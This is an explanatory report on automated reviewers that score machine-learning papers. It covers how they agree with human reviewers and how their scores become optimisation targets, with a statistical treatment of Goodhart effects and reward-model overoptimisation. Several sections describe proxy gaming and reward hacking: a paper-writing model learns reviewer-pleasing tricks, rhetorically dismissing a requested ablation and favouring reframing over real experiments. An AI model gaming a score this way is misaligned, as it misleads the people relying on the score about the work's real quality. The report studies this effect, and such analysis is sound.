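# Automated Reviewer Scores as Optimisation Targets: Agreement with Human Reviewers and Proxy Gaming

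## Automated review scores and how they become targets

An automated reviewer is a language model, or a predictor trained on past reviews, that reads a piece of work and returns a score, usually with a written review. Developers build them for many kinds of open-ended work, but the best-documented case is machine learning research papers, because conferences in that field publish many of their human reviews and ratings. An automated score becomes a target once a person or program starts choosing or changing work to raise the score.

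*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. These reviews cost less than a dollar per paper. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses a working figure of about three hours for a human review, so only automated reviews are fast and cheap enough for a program to consult thousands of times while it writes. Automated research systems now run their own loops of writing, critique and revision.

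### What a review form records

At a machine learning conference, three or four researchers usually read each submission and fill in the same form. The form that ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, published for 2026 is a good example. Reviewers summarise the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and then give six numbers. Four of them rate the paper from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent):

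- soundness: whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims
- presentation: how clear the writing is, and how well the paper places itself among earlier work
- significance: whether the problem matters and others are likely to build on the result
- originality: whether the work offers new insights, methods, data or combinations of ideas

The fifth number, the overall recommendation, runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The sixth, confidence, is how well the reviewer grasps the paper, from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (the reviewer knows the related work well and checked the mathematics). ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, had three criteria in 2026: soundness, presentation and contribution. Contribution covers roughly what ICML splits into significance and originality.

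Reviewers differ in how they combine the criteria into an overall rating. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated the common pattern from ICLR 2026 reviews and found that contribution predicted the overall rating far better than the other two criteria did. In their simplified model of the decision process, nearly 16% of accept-or-reject decisions would change if every reviewer combined their criterion ratings according to that pattern.

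The overall ratings inform the decision but don't determine it. After the first reviews appear, authors reply and may revise, and reviewers discuss the paper and can change their ratings. An area chair, a senior researcher who handles a batch of papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR's chairs say this recommendation rests on the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and the area chair's own assessment, and that scores are "not the only metric". NeurIPS, the third of the large machine learning conferences, tells its reviewers that area chairs rarely overrule a unanimous panel. In the ICLR 2024 figures on Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* page, accepted papers had mean ratings from 3.6 to 9, and rejected papers from 1 to 8. Yet if ICLR had accepted the same number of papers by first-round mean rating alone, at least three-quarters of its selections would have been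 the same, according to Arbuzov and colleagues' figures for 2023 to 2025.

Acceptance rates need similar caution. ICLR (2026) reports a rate of 27.4% for that year, based on all 19,525 valid submissions, including the quarter or so that authors withdrew. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 5,355 were accepted, or 39%.

Each conference sets its own rating scale, and organisers sometimes change it between years.

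| Conference | Possible overall ratings | Lowest rating on the accept side |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023–2025 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| ICLR 2026 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 1 to 10 | 5 |
| ICML 2026 | 1 to 6 | 4 |

Both ICLR scales in the table have an acceptance threshold of 6, but their points are not equivalent. Raising a score from just below the threshold to 6 added one point in 2025 (from 5) and two points in 2026 (from 4). ICLR changed its scale again for 2027, to four levels.

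During the ICLR 2026 discussion period, a software flaw exposed reviewers' identities, and the organisers reset every score to its value before discussion began in response. Discussion normally raises ratings. Among 2025 papers that reached a decision, Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. Paper Copilot puts the average rating of accepted papers at 6.43 in 2025 and 5.39 in 2026. The new scale and the reset both contributed to this drop, so it doesn't show that standards fell. An automated score of 5.5 could be above the average for accepted papers in 2026 but well below the average in 2025.

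### Three kinds of automated reviewer

In the simplest automated reviewers, a developer gives a general-purpose language model the paper, a description of the conference and the rating scale, and asks for a review. Lu, Lu and colleagues built the reviewer in *The AI Scientist* (2024), an early automated research system, in roughly this way. More elaborate reviewers split the job into stages. The AAAI-26 system, which had access to a code interpreter and a web search tool, examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

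Small choices in the prompt change what a score means. For ICLR 2023, the prompt in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a benchmark of automated reviewers, labels a 5 "Borderline" and an 8 "Strong Accept". On the conference's own scale, a 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold and an 8 meant a clear accept. A score therefore depends on the whole reviewer configuration: the model, the prompt, the review form, the scale, and the rule for averaging scores from repeated readings of the paper.

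A rubric-based reviewer scores listed criteria separately and combines the scores using a rule, which may be fixed in advance or fitted to past human ratings. For example, a weighted sum might give contribution a weight of 0.5, soundness 0.3 and presentation 0.2. A well-written paper with an exciting claim and a broken experiment might get 4 for contribution, 1 for soundness and 4 for presentation, for a total of 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.1 out of 4. A rule that takes the lowest criterion score would give the same paper a 1. Under the weighted sum, two more points for presentation always add 0.4, however bad the experiment is, so a system can raise its total by working on whichever criterion is easiest to improve. Kitch and Shah prove that if reviewers don't combine criteria as a weighted sum, fitting one to their ratings can, in the worst case, predict their overall ratings about as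 badly as guessing. Their own method assumes only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall rating.

The third kind is a model trained to predict ratings or acceptance. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2026) traces it back to predictors that used little more than a paper's metadata and features of its abstract. A later example, OpenReviewer, is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Such training pulls the scores towards the range that human reviewers use. It also teaches the model to associate high ratings with any feature that accompanied them in the past, including features that did nothing to make those papers good. The kinds overlap, since a fine-tuned model can also fill in a rubric.

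Models prompted to review papers without any instruction about strictness tend to accept them. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models, all since superseded, on 137 manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The prompts came from the association's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted almost two-thirds, while the conference had accepted under a quarter of its submissions. The comparison with the conference's rate is loose because the 137 manuscripts may not represent all submissions, but a reviewer that accepts nearly everything is of little use for sorting papers in any sample. A conservative reviewer is an automated reviewer instructed to be strict, for example by choosing the lower score when undecided.

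### Four uses of a score, from reporting to training

Suppose an automated research system has written a paper about removing near-duplicate text from training data. An automated reviewer scores it several times on ICLR's 2026 scale, and the scores average 5.0. How this average affects the paper depends on how it is used.

In the mildest case, the system only reports the score. If the automated reviewer overrates papers with long related-work sections, the score may be too high, but the error does not change how much related work the paper contains. It harms only readers who believe the score.

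Suppose the system now writes eight drafts, scores them all and keeps the best, which scores 5.8. It drafts the same way as before, so selection can only favour the kinds of draft it already produced. But the reviewer's errors and chance now also affect which draft is kept. The same reviewer configuration gives somewhat different scores when it is run twice on the same text, which is called repeat-run noise, and the top-scoring draft is more likely than the others to have been scored generously.

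The pressure increases again when the system reads the written review and revises the paper. Suppose the reviewer's criticisms are that the paper has no ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see whether it matters) and that the abstract overclaims. The system could run the ablation and correct the claim, or it could write a paragraph arguing that an ablation is unnecessary and scatter qualifiers through the abstract. If either revision would raise the score to 6.4, the score alone cannot show which one the system made.

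Human authors also revise in response to automated feedback. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors comments from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers and did not show those comments to reviewers or chairs. Biswas and colleagues report that area chairs at AAAI-26 could read the AI review and weigh it alongside the human reviews when deciding on a paper. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) rules out running a paper through its review system before submission and states that the AI review will carry no score or recommendation. AAAI has kept the ban on ratings for its 2027 meeting, so authors there have no automated score to optimise for, though the comments can still influence their revisions.

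The score becomes a target most fully when developers train a model on it. In reinforcement learning, they have the model write thousands of papers, treat each score as a reward, and adjust the model so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely. CycleResearcher, a paper-writing model described by Wu and colleagues, learns this way from a companion reviewer. After such training, the imaginary model in this section's example might write a first draft on near-duplicate text that scores 7.2. Some of the gain may come from better science, but the model will also have learned any trick that worked on the reviewer, and will keep using it on every topic after the developers switch the reviewer off.

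The ordering is a rule of thumb, because picking the best of ten thousand drafts can optimise a score more strongly than a single round of revision does.

### Proxies, agreement and Goodhart's law

In the last three uses, the automated score is a proxy score, which the system optimises in place of the quality that people want. Checking whether the near-duplicates paper really improved when its score rose from 5.0 to 7.2 requires a reference judgment, which is a better but more expensive assessment, such as one from a panel of human experts or a stronger automated judge. A cheaper check is a held-out reviewer, an automated reviewer whose scores and comments the generating system never sees.

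A reference judgment can be poor even though it is better than the proxy. Many developers test automated reviewers by how well they predict past human scores, but a talk hosted by NeurIPS notes that those scores are subjective and biased. They are also noisy. Arbuzov and colleagues found that, among ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, two first-round ratings of the same paper correlated at only 0.15, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 perfect agreement. After discussion, the correlation was 0.33.

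Researchers describe the match between automated and human scores in two ways. Level agreement is how close the scores are on the same scale. The mean difference (the average of automated score minus human score) shows whether the automated reviewer scores higher or lower than humans overall, and the mean absolute error (the average size of the gap) shows how far apart the scores are on average. Rank agreement is how similarly the two sets of scores order the papers. Researchers usually measure it with the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the papers' ranks in the two sets.

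An automated reviewer can agree well with humans on how papers rank but poorly on their scores, or the reverse. Suppose humans give five papers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. An automated reviewer that gives them 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8 has perfect rank agreement, but its scores are 1.8 points too high on average, and its mean absolute error is also 1.8. A reviewer that gives every paper a 5 has a mean difference of only −0.2 and a smaller mean absolute error of 1.4, but it cannot rank the papers at all. The first reviewer is more useful for choosing among drafts. It is useless for deciding whether a paper clears a fixed threshold of 6, because it passes all five papers when the human scores pass only two.

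Both measures compare different papers. Revision and training depend instead on the score change, which is the difference between the scores that one configuration gives to two successive versions of the same paper. A reviewer might rank unrelated papers well by noticing their topics or the scale of their experiments, but a revision often changes neither. The 5.8 and 6.4 drafts may differ mostly in wording. A high rank correlation across a conference's submissions is therefore rather weak evidence that a gain of 0.6 on one paper reflects a better paper.

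Proxy gaming means raising the proxy score in ways that leave the intended quality unchanged or lower it. It can happen without anyone intending it. In the example, the model learned to write more qualifiers in the abstract because they were associated with higher rewards.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to track something less well once people start optimising for it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. For example, carefully qualified abstracts may once have been a fair sign of careful authors, but they stop being one when a system has learned to qualify every abstract it writes. The law is informal and doesn't specify how much optimisation it takes to weaken a measure, or how much of the resulting improvement is real. Some of it may be real, just as a student who crams for an exam usually learns some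 of the subject.

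## Why selecting for a noisy score overstates the gain in quality

Goodhart's law leaves open how much of a rise in score is real. For the simplest kind of optimisation, keeping the best of several drafts, basic statistics gives an answer. The first step is to split a score into four parts:

score = quality + offset + bias + noise

Quality is what people want, expressed in points on the reviewer's scale. The offset is the same for every text, as when a reviewer scores everything 1.8 points too high. The bias depends on the text. For example, a reviewer might add half a point every time it scores a draft with a long related-work section. The noise is the variation in score when the reviewer is run again on the same text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score in almost the same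 way, but without the offset. They define reward hacking as training that raises the average bias while average quality stays flat or falls. They also observed this divergence in rubric-scored training.

The offset does not affect which draft is selected. If a reviewer adds 1.8 points to all eight drafts of a paper, the same draft wins by the same margin. The offset matters only when someone compares the score with a fixed threshold.

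Bias and noise both differ between drafts, so either can change which draft scores highest. Averaging four readings of each draft cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, but it leaves the bias unchanged because every reading of a draft has the same bias.

### The best of n drafts

Suppose a system writes a batch of drafts whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and so a variance of 0.16. Suppose also that bias and noise each have a variance of 0.24, and that quality, bias and noise vary independently. The score then has a variance of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and its correlation with quality is r = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaging four readings would raise r to 0.59. Even unlimited readings would raise it only to 0.63, because averaging does not reduce the bias.

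Now measure each draft's score and quality in standard deviations from the batch average. If the two are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and a straight line describes how one depends on the other), then

quality = r × score + remainder

where the remainder averages zero and has nothing to do with the score. A system that picks the top-scoring draft looks only at scores, so the remainder averages zero for the winner as well. The winner's expected quality is therefore r times its expected score.

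The expected top score depends only on the number of drafts. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula, which for the largest of n draws is

expected top score = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The formula adds up the ways in which one draft can score x while the other n − 1 score less. A close approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. The double logarithm means that the top score grows very slowly. For r = 0.5, the results are:

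| Drafts | Top score (standard deviations) | Winner's quality (standard deviations) | Gain in score (points) | Gain in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.87 | 0.47 |

Quality rises in every row, but the score overstates the rise by more as the number of drafts grows, from about 0.6 points with 4 drafts to 1.4 with 64. The gain in quality is half the gain in score when each is measured in its own standard deviations, but a quarter when both are measured in points, because quality varies half as much as the score. With independent errors, the gain in quality in points is r² times the gain in score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this for normally distributed quality and noise.

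In this example, bias and noise contribute equally to the overstatement. If the same reviewer configuration scored the best of 16 drafts again, the score would drop by about 0.53 points on average, because the noise that raised the first score would not repeat. The new score would still be about 0.53 points too high on average because of bias. Rescoring the winner takes little compute, but it can't detect bias.

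Decision analysts call this inflation the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Their example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

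Someone who knew r could correct for the curse by shrinking the winner's lead over the batch average to r² of its size. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls this kind of Goodhart effect the easiest to beat for that reason. The correction gives an unbiased forecast of the winner's quality, but if the reviewer is equally unreliable on every draft, it shrinks every score's distance from the average by the same proportion, so the same draft still wins.

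### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the effect in the table regressional Goodhart and treat it as unavoidable with any imperfect measure. They separate it from three others, which can be worse:

- **Extremal:** selection pushes the work into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Longer related-work sections may go with better papers up to three pages and with worse ones beyond that.
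- **Causal:** the system changes something that accompanied quality without causing it. Careful authors run many ablations, but adding ablation tables to a careless paper doesn't make its main experiment careful.
- **Adversarial:** another party with its own goals exploits the measure. An author who wants an acceptance, for example, may write for the reviewer's known tastes.

The cobra effect is one form of the adversarial kind. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the reward's designer overlooks some cause of the score or treats it as constant, and the agent who earns the reward finds and changes that cause. When the score rates a research paper, the cause could be the paper's framing.

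### How quality can stall or fall

Suppose a system has four days left to work on a paper. A day of experiments raises both the paper's quality and its score by 0.2 points. A day of reframing, with a bolder introduction and a tidier story, raises the score by 0.5 points without improving quality. If the system splits its time evenly, the score rises by 1.4 points and quality by 0.4. If it works only for the score, it spends all four days on reframing and the score rises by 2.0 points, which is 0.6 more than with the even split, but the paper is 0.4 points worse in quality than it would have been.

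The reviewer in this example credits experiments correctly, but reframing adds more points per day. The gain in quality depends on how quickly the returns from reframing shrink. If each further day of reframing adds half as much as the day before (0.5, 0.25, then 0.125), the system switches to experiments after two days and gains the same 0.4 points of quality as the even split. The difference in time may be larger for automated systems, since a language model can rewrite an introduction in seconds while an experiment can take hours of computing.

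Quality can also fall because the features that please the reviewer make the paper worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the assumption that everything is normal but allow the reviewer's total error to depend on quality. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. At high scores, each extra point of score then brings, on average,

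(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of quality. The batch of drafts above had a = 0.16 and b = 0.48. With c = 0, each extra point of score brings 0.25 points of quality, as before. With c = −0.16 it brings nothing, and with c = −0.20 it costs 0.17 points. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that quality keeps rising if it varies more than the error does, but here the error varies more.

The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between score and quality. When it is negative, the reviewer tends to give better drafts lower scores, even before anyone selects among them. This could happen among versions of a single paper even if the reviewer agrees reasonably well with humans across a conference. For example, if a frank paragraph on limitations adds 0.1 to quality but lowers the score by 0.3, and the drafts differ in little else, selecting for score favours the worse drafts, which omit the paragraph.

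The last way selection can overstate the gain is through rare, very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens to expected quality when a selector accepts only work scoring above a threshold and that threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of quality and has light enough tails, expected quality also rises without limit, provided quality has no ceiling. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than quality, expected quality eventually returns to that of an unselected draft, because a very high score is then almost always the result of a very large error and carries almost no information about quality.

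El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection becomes stricter, average quality first rises, then falls sharply back to its starting value. Their rule of thumb from this case is that with a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality, keeping fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive, and that safely keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal model, stricter selection is not counterproductive at any positive correlation, so the shape of the error matters as much as its size.

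A review scale with a maximum of 10 rules out unlimited errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But limited errors can do similar damage if they are rare enough to go unnoticed in testing. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that overrates a few rare bad outputs but is right about the ordinary ones, which are all equally good. A bad output might be a draft with a spectacular result caused by a bug. Suppose that 1% of drafts are like this and that the judge always prefers them. The judge looks excellent on a random sample of drafts. When it picks from 4 drafts, the one it scores highest is bad only 4% of the time, but this rises to 47% with 64 drafts and 99% with 500.

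### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far optimisation could go before quality fell. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference for quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this model. They then optimised a language model's answers to general instructions against each proxy, either by keeping the answer with the highest proxy score out of n or by reinforcement learning.

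To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised system produces answers with the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two come apart. For the best of n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for 4 answers, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the reference reward R, measured from its starting level, followed two curves:

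- best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α mainly controls how steeply the curve rises at first, and β controls how strongly it bends downwards. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers, and the gain falls to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers.

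These curves connect to the earlier table because d is the square root of the KL divergence. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n), and the KL divergence grows roughly as ln n, so under the normal model quality rises almost linearly with d. The β term measures how much the curves bend away from that line. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mostly to extremal Goodhart, and found that β shrank steadily as they made the proxy larger.

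Their best evidence for the first formula is that they chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then fitted a new experiment with up to 60,000. The two methods are harder to compare. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same reward, so a given value of d doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both.

The curves show how a proxy's scores diverge from those of a larger reference model, but an example from their appendix shows that the reference model also made errors. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest. Of 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest (0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge), while the reference model scored the tornado much lower than the sponge (−0.34 against 0.48), which is typical of overoptimisation. But of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored one about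 a pothole highest, and the reference model also scored it above the sponge, at 0.55.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. Measured against GPT-4's verdicts, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

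The cause of the decline is less certain. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. This held for the larger model on text from an ordinary chat model, but for the smaller one only on random text. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should not have fallen, so they suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tended to be bad ones. They do not rule out that OpenAI's models had heavy-tailed errors. They also prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model while being no better than it. Limiting KL divergence, a common safeguard in such training, is therefore not guaranteed to prevent this.

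Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changed their curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the achievable gain in quality grows as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of human or simulated comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes roughly ln M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on. Data raises this ceiling very slowly: the number of comparisons has to be squared to raise it by about 41%.

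Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a reference model of 70 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. With noise-free labels, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root in the rule. They leave human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

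### Which assumptions fail for paper reviewing

The correlation r has to be calculated over the drafts being selected from, because it depends on how much their quality varies. Suppose the reviewer from the table, with the same error variance of 0.48, scores all the papers at a conference, whose quality has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.4. Its correlation with quality is now 0.87. A developer who measured 0.87 on past submissions and assumed it held for eight drafts of one paper would expect about three-quarters of the gain in points to be real, when only a quarter is. The error may also vary less within one paper, since all the drafts share a topic and any bias about the topic shifts their scores equally, but it does not necessarily shrink as much as the variation in quality.

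Drafts are not independent draws either. Eight write-ups of the same experiment share its flaws, so selecting among them cannot fix a missing control. Review scales are also coarse. ICLR's 2026 scale allows only six different scores per reading, so several of 64 drafts may tie for first place, and choosing among them at random loses some of the benefit of the extra drafts.

Revision breaks the model more seriously, because the mixture of drafts changes. A system that reads the reviewer's comments can move every new draft towards what the reviewer rewards, so the average bias can rise from round to round. Reinforcement learning shifts the system itself in the same direction. The number of drafts then understates the amount of optimisation, and neither r nor the 2022 constants, which came from short answers and pairwise preferences, can be applied to a revision loop.

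Finally, nobody observes a paper's quality directly, so developers have to estimate r from human ratings, which are also noisy. Two first-round ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper correlate at 0.15. If two such ratings share nothing but the paper's quality and are equally noisy, each correlates with quality at about √0.15, or 0.39. An automated reviewer whose true correlation with quality, r, was 0.5 would then correlate at only about 0.19 with a single human rating, and a developer who took 0.19 for r would badly underestimate the real gain. Shared tastes inflate the estimate instead. If human and automated reviewers both overrate confident prose, their agreement will look like accuracy, and a system that learns to write confidently will raise both scores.

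## How closely automated scores match human ratings of human-written papers

Human reviewers disagree so often about the same paper that a correlation between automated and human scores means little without a human baseline. The best baseline comes from NeurIPS 2021, whose organisers sent 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling either one. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed the 882 duplicated papers that were still under consideration when the first reviews went out. The committees disagreed about acceptance on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment in 2014 gave almost the same result, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021)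 records the common reaction that the committees did better than chance, but not by a very large margin.

Some of the 2021 disagreements were mild. Area chairs marked the decisions that could have gone either way, and counting such near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Agreement was weakest on which papers to select for oral or spotlight presentations. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

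### Why published figures for human agreement differ

Published correlations between human ratings range from 0.15 to almost 0.6. The table lists the NeurIPS figures, those of Arbuzov and colleagues, and one from *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng's description of their automated reviewer.

| Ratings compared | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, ICLR 2025, before discussion | Arbuzov and colleagues | 0.15 |
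| Two reviewers, ICLR 2025, after discussion | Arbuzov and colleagues | 0.33 |
| Two reviewers, sample of ICLR 2025 papers | Jiang and Ng | 0.41 |
| Averages of two committees, NeurIPS 2021, initial ratings | Beygelzimer and colleagues | 0.575 |
| Averages of two committees, NeurIPS 2021, final ratings | Beygelzimer and colleagues | 0.586 |

Much of the spread comes from averaging, which cancels some of the reviewers' individual errors. If single ratings correlate at ρ, the averages of two separate panels of k reviewers correlate at

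kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With three or four reviewers on each committee, 0.575 between the averages corresponds to only 0.25 to 0.31 between individual ratings.

Discussion also affects how closely reviewers agree. At ICLR 2025, it doubled the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper, who had read each other's reviews. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees held separate discussions, and the correlation between their average ratings hardly changed. Comparing two different conferences is only suggestive, but discussion seems to make reviewers on a panel agree more with each other without making them agree much more with anyone outside it. A correlation between ratings after discussion therefore overstates how well two independent readers would agree.

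The choice of papers also affects agreement. Arbuzov and colleagues left out withdrawn papers, while Jiang and Ng left out only those without ratings. Authors often withdraw after bad reviews, so keeping their submissions adds clearly weak papers to the sample, which makes it easier for reviewers to agree on a ranking. In Jiang and Ng's test set of 147 papers, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.54, which includes the 0.33 that Arbuzov and colleagues found.

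### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

Jiang and Ng's system, usually called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, converts a paper to text and searches the web for competing methods, relevant benchmarks and other work on the same problem. It picks the most relevant papers from the results, summarises them, and writes a review based on the submission and the summaries.

The system rates each paper on seven dimensions: originality, importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the research community, and discussion of how the paper relates to earlier work. A linear regression then combines the seven ratings into a score from 1 to 10, so this report classes the system as a rubric-based reviewer with a fitted rule. Jiang and Ng drew 300 random submissions from ICLR 2025 and discarded three that had no human ratings. They fitted the regression's weights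 to match the human ratings on 150 of the remaining papers and tested it on the other 147.

The score's Spearman correlation with one human rating was 0.42, and two human ratings correlated at 0.41, so the automated reviewer predicted a human's rating about as well as another human's rating did. That is a good result for a system that took no part in the discussion, but a higher correlation is possible. Under the same assumptions that turned 0.15 into 0.39 earlier, a reviewer that measured the humans' shared judgment perfectly would correlate with a single rating at √0.41, or 0.64. The sample is also too small to rule out that the automated reviewer is somewhat worse or somewhat better than a human.

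Jiang and Ng found that one human rating predicted acceptance better than the automated score did, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.75. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. As Jiang and Ng point out, the human rating had an advantage because it had helped to determine which papers got in.

A simple model gives a sense of how large this advantage can be. Suppose that ratings are normally distributed, every paper gets four of them, each pair correlates at 0.41, and the conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest averages. A panel member's rating then has an AUC of about 0.86. A rating from an equally good reviewer outside the panel has a lower AUC, about 0.76, because it isn't part of the average. The model ignores area chairs, but its results are close to the published figures of 0.84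 and 0.75. The gap between those figures is therefore about what we would expect if the automated reviewer were as good as one human.

The regression also helps with level agreement because it ties the scores to the range that ICLR reviewers used in 2025. The website therefore shows a score only to users who choose ICLR as their target. However, a regression fitted to noisy ratings gives scores that vary less than the ratings, so very strong and very weak papers tend to get scores too close to the middle.

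### The AI Scientist's reviewer before and after its knowledge cutoff

The reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist in 2024 was an earlier attempt to imitate a whole committee. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system filled in the NeurIPS review form, reconsidered its answers, worked from sample human reviews and merged several reviews into one.

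Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested these components separately with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Combining five reviews was the only one that improved every measure, so they kept it and dropped the self-criticism and the samples. In the final version, o4-mini reviews a paper five times, then acts as an area chair and decides whether to accept it.

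A model's training data may include the decisions on older papers, so Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and separately on papers from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. For a human baseline, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and scoring the other committee's decisions against them.

On samples with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the automated reviewer's accuracy was 0.691 before the cutoff, against 0.660 for humans, and 0.660 after it, against 0.663. Neither difference was statistically significant. The small drop after the cutoff suggests that memorised decisions contributed little. But equal accuracy on balanced samples hides a large difference in strictness:

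| Measure | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbalanced samples | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of those that ICLR rejected. These error rates imply that the automated reviewer accepted about two-thirds of the 2025 sample, of which ICLR had accepted 44%. Rejecting all of the older papers would also have given an accuracy of 0.65, so raw accuracy is not very informative here.

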